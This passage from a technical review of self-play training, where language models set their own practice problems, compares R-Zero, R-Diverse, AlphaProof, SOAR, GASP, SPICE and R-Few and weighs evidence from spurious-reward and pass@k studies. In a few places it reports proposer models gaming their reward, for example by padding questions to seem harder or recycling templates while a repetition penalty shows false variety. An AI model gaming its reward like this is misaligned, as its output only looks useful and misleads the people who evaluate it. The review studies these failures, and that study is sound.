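where $a_i$ is the reward for $i$ minus the current average reward. If both earn the same reward and this is above average, the more common one pulls ahead, because the proposer writes it more often and so gets more updates from it.

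Suppose a proposer writes one good kind of problem 2% of the time, an equally good kind 1% of the time, and a worthless kind otherwise. Under this equation, by the time the worthless kind has shrunk to 1% of the output, the first good kind makes up 97% and the second only 2%. Sinha and colleagues call such a collapse unavoidable, which is slightly too strong, because if everything the proposer still writes earns the same reward, every $a_i$ is zero and the rewards no longer change the mix of problems, though there may not be much variety left by then.

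In self-play, the solver's progress should counteract the loss of variety, because the proposer stops being rewarded for a kind of problem once the solver has mastered it. But R-Zero freezes the solver while the proposer trains, and the proposer can often make a mastered template hard again by changing the numbers. It can also drop a template and return to it later.

Some systems do compare problems with one another, as STP does when it reweights its conjectures to resemble the unproved statements. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a score for shared runs of words, and penalises each question in proportion to the size of its group. It missed the similarity between the three "MATHEMATICS" questions, probably because they came from different iterations and R-Zero only compares questions within a batch. Li and colleagues blame BLEU, but the first two questions share fourteen consecutive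 words and have a BLEU score of about 0.7, where 1 means identical. BLEU is less reliable when two questions use different stories for the same calculation.

### Comparing solutions instead of sentences

Li and colleagues call this problem a "diversity illusion". In their R-Zero runs, the repetition penalty kept falling while the questions came to require increasingly similar skills, both within an iteration and across iterations.

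To compare skills, R-Diverse has a coding model turn each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The numbers in the question become arguments (`n1`, `n2`, etc.), and the unknowns become `x` and `y`. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes nearly the same function as one about cars and motorcycles. A second model turns each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the functions are.

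R-Diverse also remembers the questions from earlier iterations that passed its difficulty filter. If $m$ is a new question's similarity to the closest of these and $\mu$ is its average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\,[m-0.5]_+ + \tfrac12\,[\mu-0.25]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term targets copies, and the second targets questions from a region that the proposer has already explored heavily. An exact copy loses 0.25 through the first term. Since the reward for difficulty can reach 0.5, a copy that splits the solver's attempts evenly can still outscore a new question on which 80% of them agree, which earns 0.2. The penalty discourages repetition without ruling it out.

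With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9 by the fifth iteration, almost back to its starting level. R-Diverse's average rose in every iteration and reached 52.6. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero scored 53.1 after five iterations and R-Diverse scored 56.5.

The steady rise may be partly due to chance. In the fourth iteration, the smaller model's average rose by about one point, but only because of its scores on two AIME competitions with thirty problems each. Its average on the other five benchmarks fell. R-Zero's six-point drop is less likely to be due to chance.

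R-Diverse still takes its answer keys from the solver's vote, so its results support Huang and colleagues' suspicion that wrong keys alone did not cause R-Zero's decline. Removing the memory penalty lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it by 2.1. Part of the benefit also came from reusing old questions, which make up 30% of the solver's training set. Leaving them out lowered the score by 1.4 points.

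Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest predecessors. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. The researchers told GPT-4o to count any two questions with the same core technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the difference between the systems is more informative than the percentages themselves.

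### Blocking part of the vocabulary

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts the vocabulary the proposer can write with and leaves the reward unchanged. For each batch, the method sets the probability of a random 15% or 25% of the fragments in the proposer's vocabulary to zero, sparing the few that the output format requires. If a favourite template depends on ten particular fragments with no substitutes, blocking 25% leaves all ten available in only about 6% of batches. The proposer can work around the blocked fragments in any one batch, but it can't rely on a fixed workaround because the next batch blocks different ones. The method applies both when the proposer trains and when it writes questions for the solver.

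Dineen and colleagues measured variety in several ways, including the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) explains, a set that scores $m$ is as diverse as $m$ completely dissimilar items. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of items, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and the score is

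$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

A hundred copies of one question score 1. A hundred questions score 4 if they form four equal groups, with identical questions within each group and no similarity between groups. Two questions with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2. The score depends on the embedding, which may treat two questions as similar because they share a topic, even if their methods are unrelated.

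Proposers can be narrow before any training. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 requests each without examples, and the two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored only 12.0 and 11.1. (Human examples in the prompt raised the score to as much as 29.1.)

In Dineen and colleagues' runs of R-Zero without dropout, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. With the 8-billion-parameter model, average agreement among the solver's attempts rose from 0.71 to 0.92, so most questions had become too easy. The overlap in wording between questions hardly changed, so a check on wording alone would have missed the narrowing. When dropout blocked a quarter of the vocabulary, that overlap was about half as large, the Vendi score was about 15 higher, and the estimated amount of learnable structure in the questions was about 35% higher.

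The solver's gains depended on its size:

| Average on six mathematics benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| No dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points from the stronger setting, but over four fifths of the gain came from three small competition sets. Its score on MATH problems fell slightly. The same setting hurt the smaller model, which probably had fewer ways to express the same thing.

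Some of the gain from dropout may come from a larger number of suitable questions. At the end of training, 17.6% of the larger proposer's questions were of suitable difficulty with dropout, compared with 6.4% without it. (In Pu and colleagues' runs, the share of tasks admitted late in training was under 1%.) With dropout, 325 of the suitable questions also had correct answers, compared with 163 without it. The Vendi score remained higher with dropout among questions that another model judged well-posed, so the added variety did not come only from confused questions.

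Dineen and colleagues also trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on questions from each run, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5 mini had confirmed. The model averaged 41.3 with questions from the dropout run and 38.2 with those from the ordinary run. This is better evidence that the questions themselves had improved, because faulty answers and the interaction between proposer and solver no longer affected the result.

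### Can a closed loop add anything?

Penalties and blocked words spread the proposer's output over more of what the model can already write. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that this can't go on forever. When one model writes the questions, the solutions and the feedback, everything in the loop comes from the same parameters. In information theory, a fixed procedure $f$ can't add information to its input $X$:

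$$H(f(X))\le H(X),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures the total information. A model that never learned the year of some treaty can ask itself a thousand questions about the treaty and take a vote on each, and it still won't find out the year.

A closed loop can make existing information easier to use. A weak proposer can set tasks for a stronger solver because some problems are easier to create than to solve. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. In Absolute Zero's abduction tasks, the solver also works backwards, from a program's output to its input. Practice on such tasks can teach the solver methods that were implicit in the model's knowledge but that it couldn't yet apply.

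Liu and colleagues measure this with a quantity called epiplexity, from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Among all models $P$ that run within a fixed computing budget, one looks for the model that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

Here $|P|$ is the model's length as a program, and the other term is how much of the data $X$ remains unpredictable given the model. The epiplexity is the length of the best model. It is low both for a sentence repeated a million times, which a short program predicts perfectly, and for coin flips, which no program can predict. It is higher for chess games, because a more detailed model predicts them better.

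In a small experiment with Absolute Zero's task types, the estimated epiplexity of the proposed tasks fluctuated across iterations instead of growing. Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement requires outside material, a model whose capacity grows, and a proposer and checker that keep up with the solver. The experiment shows that this loop stalled, but without a comparison run that used outside material, it doesn't show that the lack of it was the cause.

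AlphaZero is a counterexample to a strict reading of the argument. The rules of chess and the training algorithm take little space to write down, yet AlphaZero ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. Finzi and colleagues point out that the classical inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains no information from a proof, because the theorem already follows from the axioms. A real model can't compute everything that follows from the information it has, so it can gain information from the result of a long computation.

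Liu and colleagues accept this and build on it, so the remaining disagreement is about how soon a closed loop reaches its limit. The inequality sets that limit but gives no reason to think current systems are near it, and even a few axioms of arithmetic imply infinitely many theorems.

A checker also adds information the model lacked. Each verdict from Lean carries at most one bit, and close to one bit only when the model is about equally likely to succeed or fail. Lean's verdicts on the 241 million proofs in Dong and Ma's run could therefore have supplied up to 30 megabytes, although many must have been predictable. In an arithmetic test in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million of another model's unchecked answers did worse than the model that wrote them, but selecting the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy.

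The kind of checker limits what a model can learn. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) proves for a simple statistical model that repeated training on filtered output eventually reproduces what the checker treats as correct, including its errors. Lean makes essentially no errors in checking proofs, but it doesn't assess which theorems are worth proving. The paper's result is most worrying for systems like R-Zero, where even the verdicts come from the model.

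### Endlessly different sums

Varied problems are easy to generate if variety is the only requirement. A one-line program that generates sums of two random twelve-digit numbers can produce about $8\times10^{23}$ different problems, but a solver that can already add learns nothing from them.

R-Diverse's comparison would detect this generator's repetition, because every question becomes `n1 + n2`. It would work less well on a generator that strings random operations together, such as reversing the digits of a number, multiplying by 23 and taking the remainder on division by 91. Choosing one of ten operations at each of eight steps gives 100 million different procedures that nobody has a reason to carry out.

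Li and colleagues print a self-play question that goes further in this direction. A positive integer $n$ is defined as "super-divisible" if, for every divisor $d$ of $n$, the remainder of $\varphi(n)$ on division by $d$ is prime, where $\varphi(n)$ counts the positive integers up to $n$ that share no factor with it other than 1. The task is to find the smallest super-divisible number with a further property. No super-divisible numbers exist, because 1 divides every $n$ and always leaves remainder 0, which isn't prime. Li and colleagues present super-divisibility as a novel concept and a sign of growing sophistication.

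Measuring learnable structure, or epiplexity, rules out some variety that offers nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. One rule, rule 30, produces endlessly different patterns, but the models made no progress in predicting them, so the epiplexity was close to zero. However, an invented calendar with hundreds of irregular leap-year rules would have plenty of learnable structure but no use. Both Finzi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether the structure helps with any particular task.

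Rewarding breadth doesn't reliably help either. Mishra's own system, Prism, pays the proposer a bonus for questions from neglected groups. It covered 107 of the 128 groups and scored 81.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 79.6% for R-Zero. With a much smaller or larger bonus, it scored below R-Zero.

A narrow set of problems can be appropriate when the goal is to solve one particular problem. AlphaProof, for example, trains on millions of variants of a single hard problem.

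## Tying problems to outside goals and texts

Difficulty and variety don't give a proposer a direction, so several systems take one from outside the self-play loop. A system can show the proposer a target problem and have it write easier versions. It can also reward the proposer for the solver's progress on a set of real problems that the proposer never sees. Other options are to give the proposer a document that contains the answers to its questions, or a small collection of human-written examples.

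A target problem gives the proposer a topic, but practice on the proposed problems may not lead to a solution of the target. Measuring progress shows whether a batch of problems helped, without suggesting what to write next. Documents contain facts the model may not know, and human examples keep the questions within a range of subjects and styles. Some systems combine these anchors with other controls. In SGS, for example, the proposer receives a target problem and the Guide grades the problem it writes.

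### A course of practice for one theorem

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, is a 3-billion-parameter prover that searches for a proof step by step, much as AlphaZero searches for a move. Its general training uses about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. If the trained prover can't solve a new problem, it can be trained further for that problem alone through test-time reinforcement learning.

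A fixed version of Google's Gemini writes variants of the target. Its prompt contains examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants. The examples illustrate methods in the tradition of George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as simplifying a problem, generalising it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. For an inequality about $n$ numbers, the variants might include the two-number case, a stronger inequality, and a version with one assumption removed.

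A program adds more variants by systematically changing the target's assumptions or conclusion. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, serve as starting points for others, for up to 15 rounds. Without duplicates, this gives hundreds of thousands of variants per target. (The paper's abstract speaks of millions.)

A variant only has to be a statement that Lean can read. It can be false, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them and learns from both. Gemini earns no reward for difficulty, so it can't learn to pad its statements. Only after the variants are generated does a scheduler use the pass rate, giving priority to variants that are new or that the prover solves only some of the time. In SGS, a frozen proposer soon ran out of suitable problems, but AlphaProof needs variants only until the prover solves the target.

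DeepMind tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
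| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest training used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the gain can't be credited entirely to the variants. Extending search from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the olympiad problems. If search had continued to improve at that rate, another thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points, compared with the 14.6 from training on variants. Search may well have levelled off before then, in which case this estimate understates the variants' contribution.

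At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of this training. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. It was the first medal-level result by an AI system. The two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. AlphaProof also did poorly in combinatorics on past olympiads, solving only 20% of those problems, compared with more than 70% each in algebra and number theory.

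### Rewarding measured progress

AlphaProof's variant generator gets no feedback on which of its variants helped. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward a proposer for questions that do help. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a teacher that proposes questions and a student that solves them. The outside material is a set of competition problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts, half used for training and half for the final test.

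In each step, the teacher writes several batches of 64 questions with answers. A copy of the student trains on one batch for just ten updates and then tries 64 hard problems from the training half. Every question in batch $X_k$ earns the teacher the same reward,

$$R(X_k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{student trained on }X_k)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{current student}),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy on the hard problems. The system then discards the copy. Once the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, however, the student trained on the best batch becomes the new current student. The teacher never sees the hard problems, only the reward.

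One percentage point of 64 problems is less than one problem, so the reward is noisy. Sundaram and colleagues reduce the noise by training several students on each batch and averaging their gains.

No run replaced the student more than four times, so at most 256 questions were responsible for its progress. To test these questions, the researchers trained a fresh student on them together with the hard problems. Within 32 attempts, this student found correct answers to 18.9% of the hard test problems from MATH, compared with 9.6% for a student trained on the hard problems alone. Giving the second student four times as many attempts per problem during training added only 2.8 points. On HARP, another set of competition problems, the teacher's questions added 4.2 points.

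The questions also helped with hard problems from a third collection, OlympiadBench, which was not used in the reward. This makes it less likely that the teacher had merely found a quirk of the problems used to reward it. Human-written practice problems still helped more. The questions from the MATH run produced about three quarters of the gain from adding MATH's 6,750 ordinary training problems.

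For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a learnability reward. Their questions helped less on average, and those from one teacher led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. The questions were also less varied, with a Vendi score of 10.8, compared with 34.9 for an untrained teacher and 32.0 and 34.7 for teachers rewarded for progress. Some students did about as well with the untrained teacher's questions as with the trained teacher's. The model could therefore already write useful questions, and the reward mainly made it do so more reliably.

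This reward takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for programming tasks, with 16 student training runs in every step. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), while 200 steps of CompassPlay's own method took 95. The rebuilt SOAR's coding accuracy ended below its starting level. But this was a single short run with one model in both roles, and the original SOAR runs lasted up to 200 steps, so the result is weak evidence against SOAR.

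*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a test that needs no training. A model splits a hard problem into smaller ones, and another model attempts the hard problem with the smaller ones and their worked solutions in its prompt. The split counts as useful if this raises the second model's accuracy. The test shows whether the smaller problems work as hints, but they may be less useful as practice. A split passes if even one of several models improves, so some splits probably pass by luck.

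### Does a useful question need a correct answer?

SOAR has no checker for the teacher's answers, and most of them were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of the questions behind the student's progress had a fully correct answer, and that 63% were well-posed. One of the teacher's questions asks for the value of $x$ in

$$x^3-y^3=(2x+3y)y^2$$

and gives the answer 3, although $x$ depends on $y$.

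The teachers with the learnability reward gave correct answers more often (55% of the time), but their questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a model that has stopped improving, a question's structure and content matter more than a correct answer.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the questions with more correct answers were also much less varied. Many of the wrong answers may have had no effect on training. For example, if none of the student's attempts at the equation above gives 3, the question causes no update. Most of the improvement could then have come from the questions with correct answers. Where wrong answers did cause updates, the errors may have partly cancelled out, as Wilson and colleagues found with wrong votes.

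SOAR can tolerate wrong answers in the teacher's batches because the teacher's reward depends on the student's accuracy on hard problems with known correct answers. A batch that taught the student a harmful mistake would tend to reduce that accuracy, which would lower the teacher's reward. R-Zero lacks this correction because its reward never depends on a known answer.

### Stepping stones towards unsolved programs

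*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar et al., 2026) builds on Absolute Zero but shows the hard problems to the proposer instead of using them in the reward. Its targets are programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Out of 601 problems, it uses the 146 that remained unsolved in 100 attempts by the starting model, by models trained on the real problems, and by a model trained with Absolute Zero.

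The proposer sees one of these targets and writes an easier version, called a lemma. It then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the target again. Jana and colleagues hide the target at this point so that the proposer raises the difficulty gradually and doesn't copy the target's surface features. For a pass rate $p$, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{lemma}}=[4p(1-p)]^5,\qquad r_{\text{lift}}=10p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9.$$

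The first is highest at $p=0.5$ and applies between 0.3 and 0.7. The second is highest at $p=0.1$ and applies between 0.1 and 0.5. Outside these ranges, the proposer gets a penalty.

In one target, a man in iron armour walks around a grid and gets stuck in any cell next to a magnet. The task is to find the largest number of cells he can reach from a single starting cell. The lemma is to find the largest connected group of open cells in a maze, which keeps reachability but drops the magnets. The lift adds diagonal connections and more complicated walls. This makes the lemma harder but brings it no closer to the target, where the difficulty is that a cell next to a magnet can be reachable from several separate areas. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the steps lead towards the target, and that models often make a problem harder just by adding constraints.

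Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once, though a model that had solved a target often failed on it at the next test. The model trained with Absolute Zero solved none, because the researchers had removed every problem it could solve. A more informative comparison is with a version of GASP that skipped the easier lemma and went straight to hard variants. It solved only two.

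On 216 more recent problems, GASP found a correct program within 20 attempts 33.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for training on the real problems. GASP's lead over Absolute Zero is five or six problems. The researchers also chose the best version from each run by its score on these same problems, which inflates the result somewhat.

*SWE-growth*, which trains models to repair software, starts from 101 real issues. It also ties its tasks to a second, frozen model by selecting those that the frozen model solves more often than the solver does, a criterion similar to the regret estimate in PAIRED. This filters out impossible tasks but can also exclude tasks that the solver could learn and the frozen model can't do. Each model gets only four or eight attempts, so a single lucky attempt can decide whether a task qualifies.

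### Questions from documents

Hard problems can direct practice, but they contain few facts. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to supply facts. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a document and writes a multiple-choice or short-answer question. It takes the correct answer from the text, so the answer can contain facts that the model never learned. The solver has to answer without seeing the document.

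The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts match the document's answer. Liu and colleagues trained four models on 20,000 documents and measured the average score on eleven benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
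| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

Not all of this lead comes from the documents. Removing them lowered the smaller Qwen model's average from 43.9 to 40.7. Keeping them but switching to Absolute Zero's reward, $1-p$, lowered it from 44.9 to 40.7, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much. (The two figures for the full system come from different parts of the paper.)

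Liu and colleagues show how the questions about one passage changed during training. The passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An early question asks for the Moon's diameter, which the solver either remembers or doesn't. A later one describes an alien planet whose moon, 374,000 km away, just covers its star in an eclipse. The moon and star are as large as ours, and the question asks how far away the star is. Since the two must look equally large,

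$$d=374{,}000\times\frac{1{,}391{,}000}{3{,}475}\approx 149.7\text{ million km}.$$

This question is much better because the solver has to reason about angles and proportions, but its answer key is less reliable. The passage gives the Moon's diameter directly, whereas the alien star's distance is correct only if the proposer chose suitable numbers. The more reasoning a question requires, the less the document guarantees its answer. The alien star question is also multiple-choice, and the correct option is the familiar distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver could pick it without doing the calculation.

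People can influence what the model learns by choosing its documents, without writing any questions themselves. The smaller Qwen model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning when it had only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 when it had only general ones.

### A small share of human examples

R-Few, by Yu and colleagues, keeps R-Zero's loop and adds a sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The sample is 1% or 5% of the collection (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The proposer sees zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mix of the examples and the proposer's questions.

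With the larger sample, R-Few raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on nine benchmarks from 49.9 to 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. With the smaller sample, the average was 55.1. General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection, scored 56.0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few scored 50.7 with the larger sample and R-Zero scored 48.2, both well below General-Reasoner's 54.3.

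It is hard to tell how much of R-Few's gain comes from better self-posed questions, because Yu and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on the same 11,600 examples without self-play. Part of the gain depends on training the proposer. When the proposer was left untrained, the larger model's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in general reasoning. The model still scored slightly higher than R-Zero, whose proposer was trained but had no human examples.

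Yu and colleagues also tracked how the questions changed during training. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but the questions also became far longer, and longer questions contain more different word pairs even if their content is no more varied. In R-Few, variety and length stayed stable.

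Questions became harder in both R-Zero and R-Few, as measured by how often a fixed model disagreed with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase in R-Zero mainly to longer questions and the increase in R-Few to deeper reasoning. Their explanation for R-Zero fits the padded statements in SGS without its Guide. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare questions of equal length, so they haven't shown that length caused the difficulty.

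R-Few's examples keep the proposer close to human questions, but the answers to new questions still come from the solver's vote, as in R-Zero. R-Few may therefore reduce padding and repetition without making the solver's shared mistakes less of a problem.

The choice of examples influences the training, as the choice of documents does in SPICE. When Yu and colleagues took the examples from a single subject, the model generally improved most in that subject, although mathematics examples also helped in many others.

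### Who chooses the problems?

All of these systems reintroduce some human choice, but they leave different decisions to the proposer:

| System | What people supply | What the proposer decides |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | one target at a time, 791 example variants | which variants to practise on |
| SOAR | hard problems with answers | all the practice questions and their answers |
| GASP | 146 unsolved problems with tests | the easier and harder versions |
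| SPICE | 20,000 documents | what to ask about each document |
| R-Few | about 2,300 or 11,600 questions with answers | new questions, with or without examples to follow |

One could object that such systems no longer choose their own problems, because people decide which theorem to prove or which subjects to study, and the proposer only writes the exercises. By this standard, STP doesn't fully choose its own problems either, since all its conjectures start from theorems in an existing collection.

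Even when the target comes from outside, these systems still choose the intermediate steps, which can be the hard part. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment with star-shaped graphs, some easier problems helped the model solve the target, while others taught it a habit that failed on the target. SOAR's teacher had to find useful questions without seeing the targets. Mathematicians, too, often work on problems that others posed and find their own lemmas.

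This reply is convincing for AlphaProof and SOAR, where the intermediate problems led to measurable progress on the targets. It applies less well to SPICE and R-Few, because their questions aren't meant to help solve any particular problem. Their proposers have more freedom to choose a goal, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that goal is worthwhile.

A fixed set of targets also runs out eventually. Jana and colleagues suggest replacing targets as the model improves, but do not say how. If people choose the new targets, the system still depends on people for direction. To choose its own, the system needs a way to recognise problems worth solving, and a target's pass rate does not help because it starts at zero.

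## What benchmark gains show about the problems

Researchers usually judge a proposer by how much its solver improves on tests that people wrote. When a model practises on problems it posed itself and then scores higher in competition mathematics, the gain shows that the problems were meaningful only if it reflects greater ability, came from work on those particular problems, and would have been smaller with less sensible tasks. A score can rise even when none of these conditions holds.

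### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues say that Absolute Zero uses "zero data", meaning that the model writes every task it trains on, apart from one starting example. Earlier "zero" methods trained a model without worked solutions but still needed a collection of questions with answers.

"Zero data" accurately describes the self-play stage, but not everything that went into the final model. The model had already trained on a vast amount of human mathematics and code, so it could write plausible programming exercises before self-play began. Zhao and colleagues also wrote prompts describing a good task, designed the three task types and chose Python as the checker, partly because earlier work had found that training on code improves reasoning. People also decide when to stop a run, which matters in a system like R-Zero, whose scores peak and then fall.

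Pretraining affected the results. After practice on programs alone, the Coder version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and overtook the ordinary version. The practice may have improved its reasoning, which then carried over to mathematics, or it may have brought out mathematical ability the model already had. Zhao and colleagues favour the first explanation because code models trained on human programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. This is a fair argument for the self-posed tasks, unless those models started with less unused ability.

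### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how much unused ability a model can have. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on human-written questions and varied only the reward. These are its gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
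| Answers that match the model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answers that match the vote, using only questions where the vote is wrong | 24.1 |
| Each answer with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identify one such habit, writing solutions partly in Python even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its solutions and got 60.9% of these right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, it used Python in about 90% of solutions or more. If both accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, so the habit probably explains only part of the gain.

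Memorization may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, the rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly did better.

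Some of the starting scores were also too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply reduces the accuracy of untrained Qwen models, so part of the apparent learning may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model prompted with a few worked examples.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' tests, and some got worse. This matters for self-play because many of its results come from Qwen models. But later work shows that gains from random rewards aren't confined to Qwen models or to memorised tests. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards after replacing the questions with strings of random fragments, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem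 and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The best of 32 runs overstates the typical gain. In a related experiment by Mao and colleagues, with random rewards on a fixed set of answers, the best run reached 80% while the average gain was 4.5 points. The effect also depended on pretraining. Random rewards did little for earlier versions of the model, and large gains appeared only after its developers began a final stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused material. Still, a model can improve greatly on real problems after training on questions that contain no mathematics, so a benchmark gain alone is poor evidence that the training problems were meaningful.

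*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested random rewards in a self-play system whose proposer reads passages of mathematical text and writes questions with answers. With its usual rewards, self-play raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six benchmarks from 24.6 to 38.3. Completely random rewards reduced it to 0.75. When the random rewards went only to answers in the correct format, the average reached 32.2, more than half of the full gain. That share is slightly overstated, because preliminary training had lowered the model's score. The original model scored 26.8 with four worked examples in the prompt, and measured from that score the share is just under half. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require the proposer's answers, although they evidently helped.

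### One attempt or many

Another way to look for new ability is to give the model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@$k$, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first success rate to 90% but reduces the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

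Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human problems did better in one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to be the main reason, because for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a starting model solved, at least one of its solutions had sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas imitating a stronger model can teach it new ones.

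Later studies make that conclusion less certain. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models, including four from Yue and colleagues' study, and found no statistically reliable reversal in any of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. Limits on answer length had distorted the results, since starting models tend to write longer answers than trained ones. In one comparison, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's. With a longer limit and new problems, two small trained models fell behind their starting model, but two larger ones didn't. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. In Yang's own training runs, though, all four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

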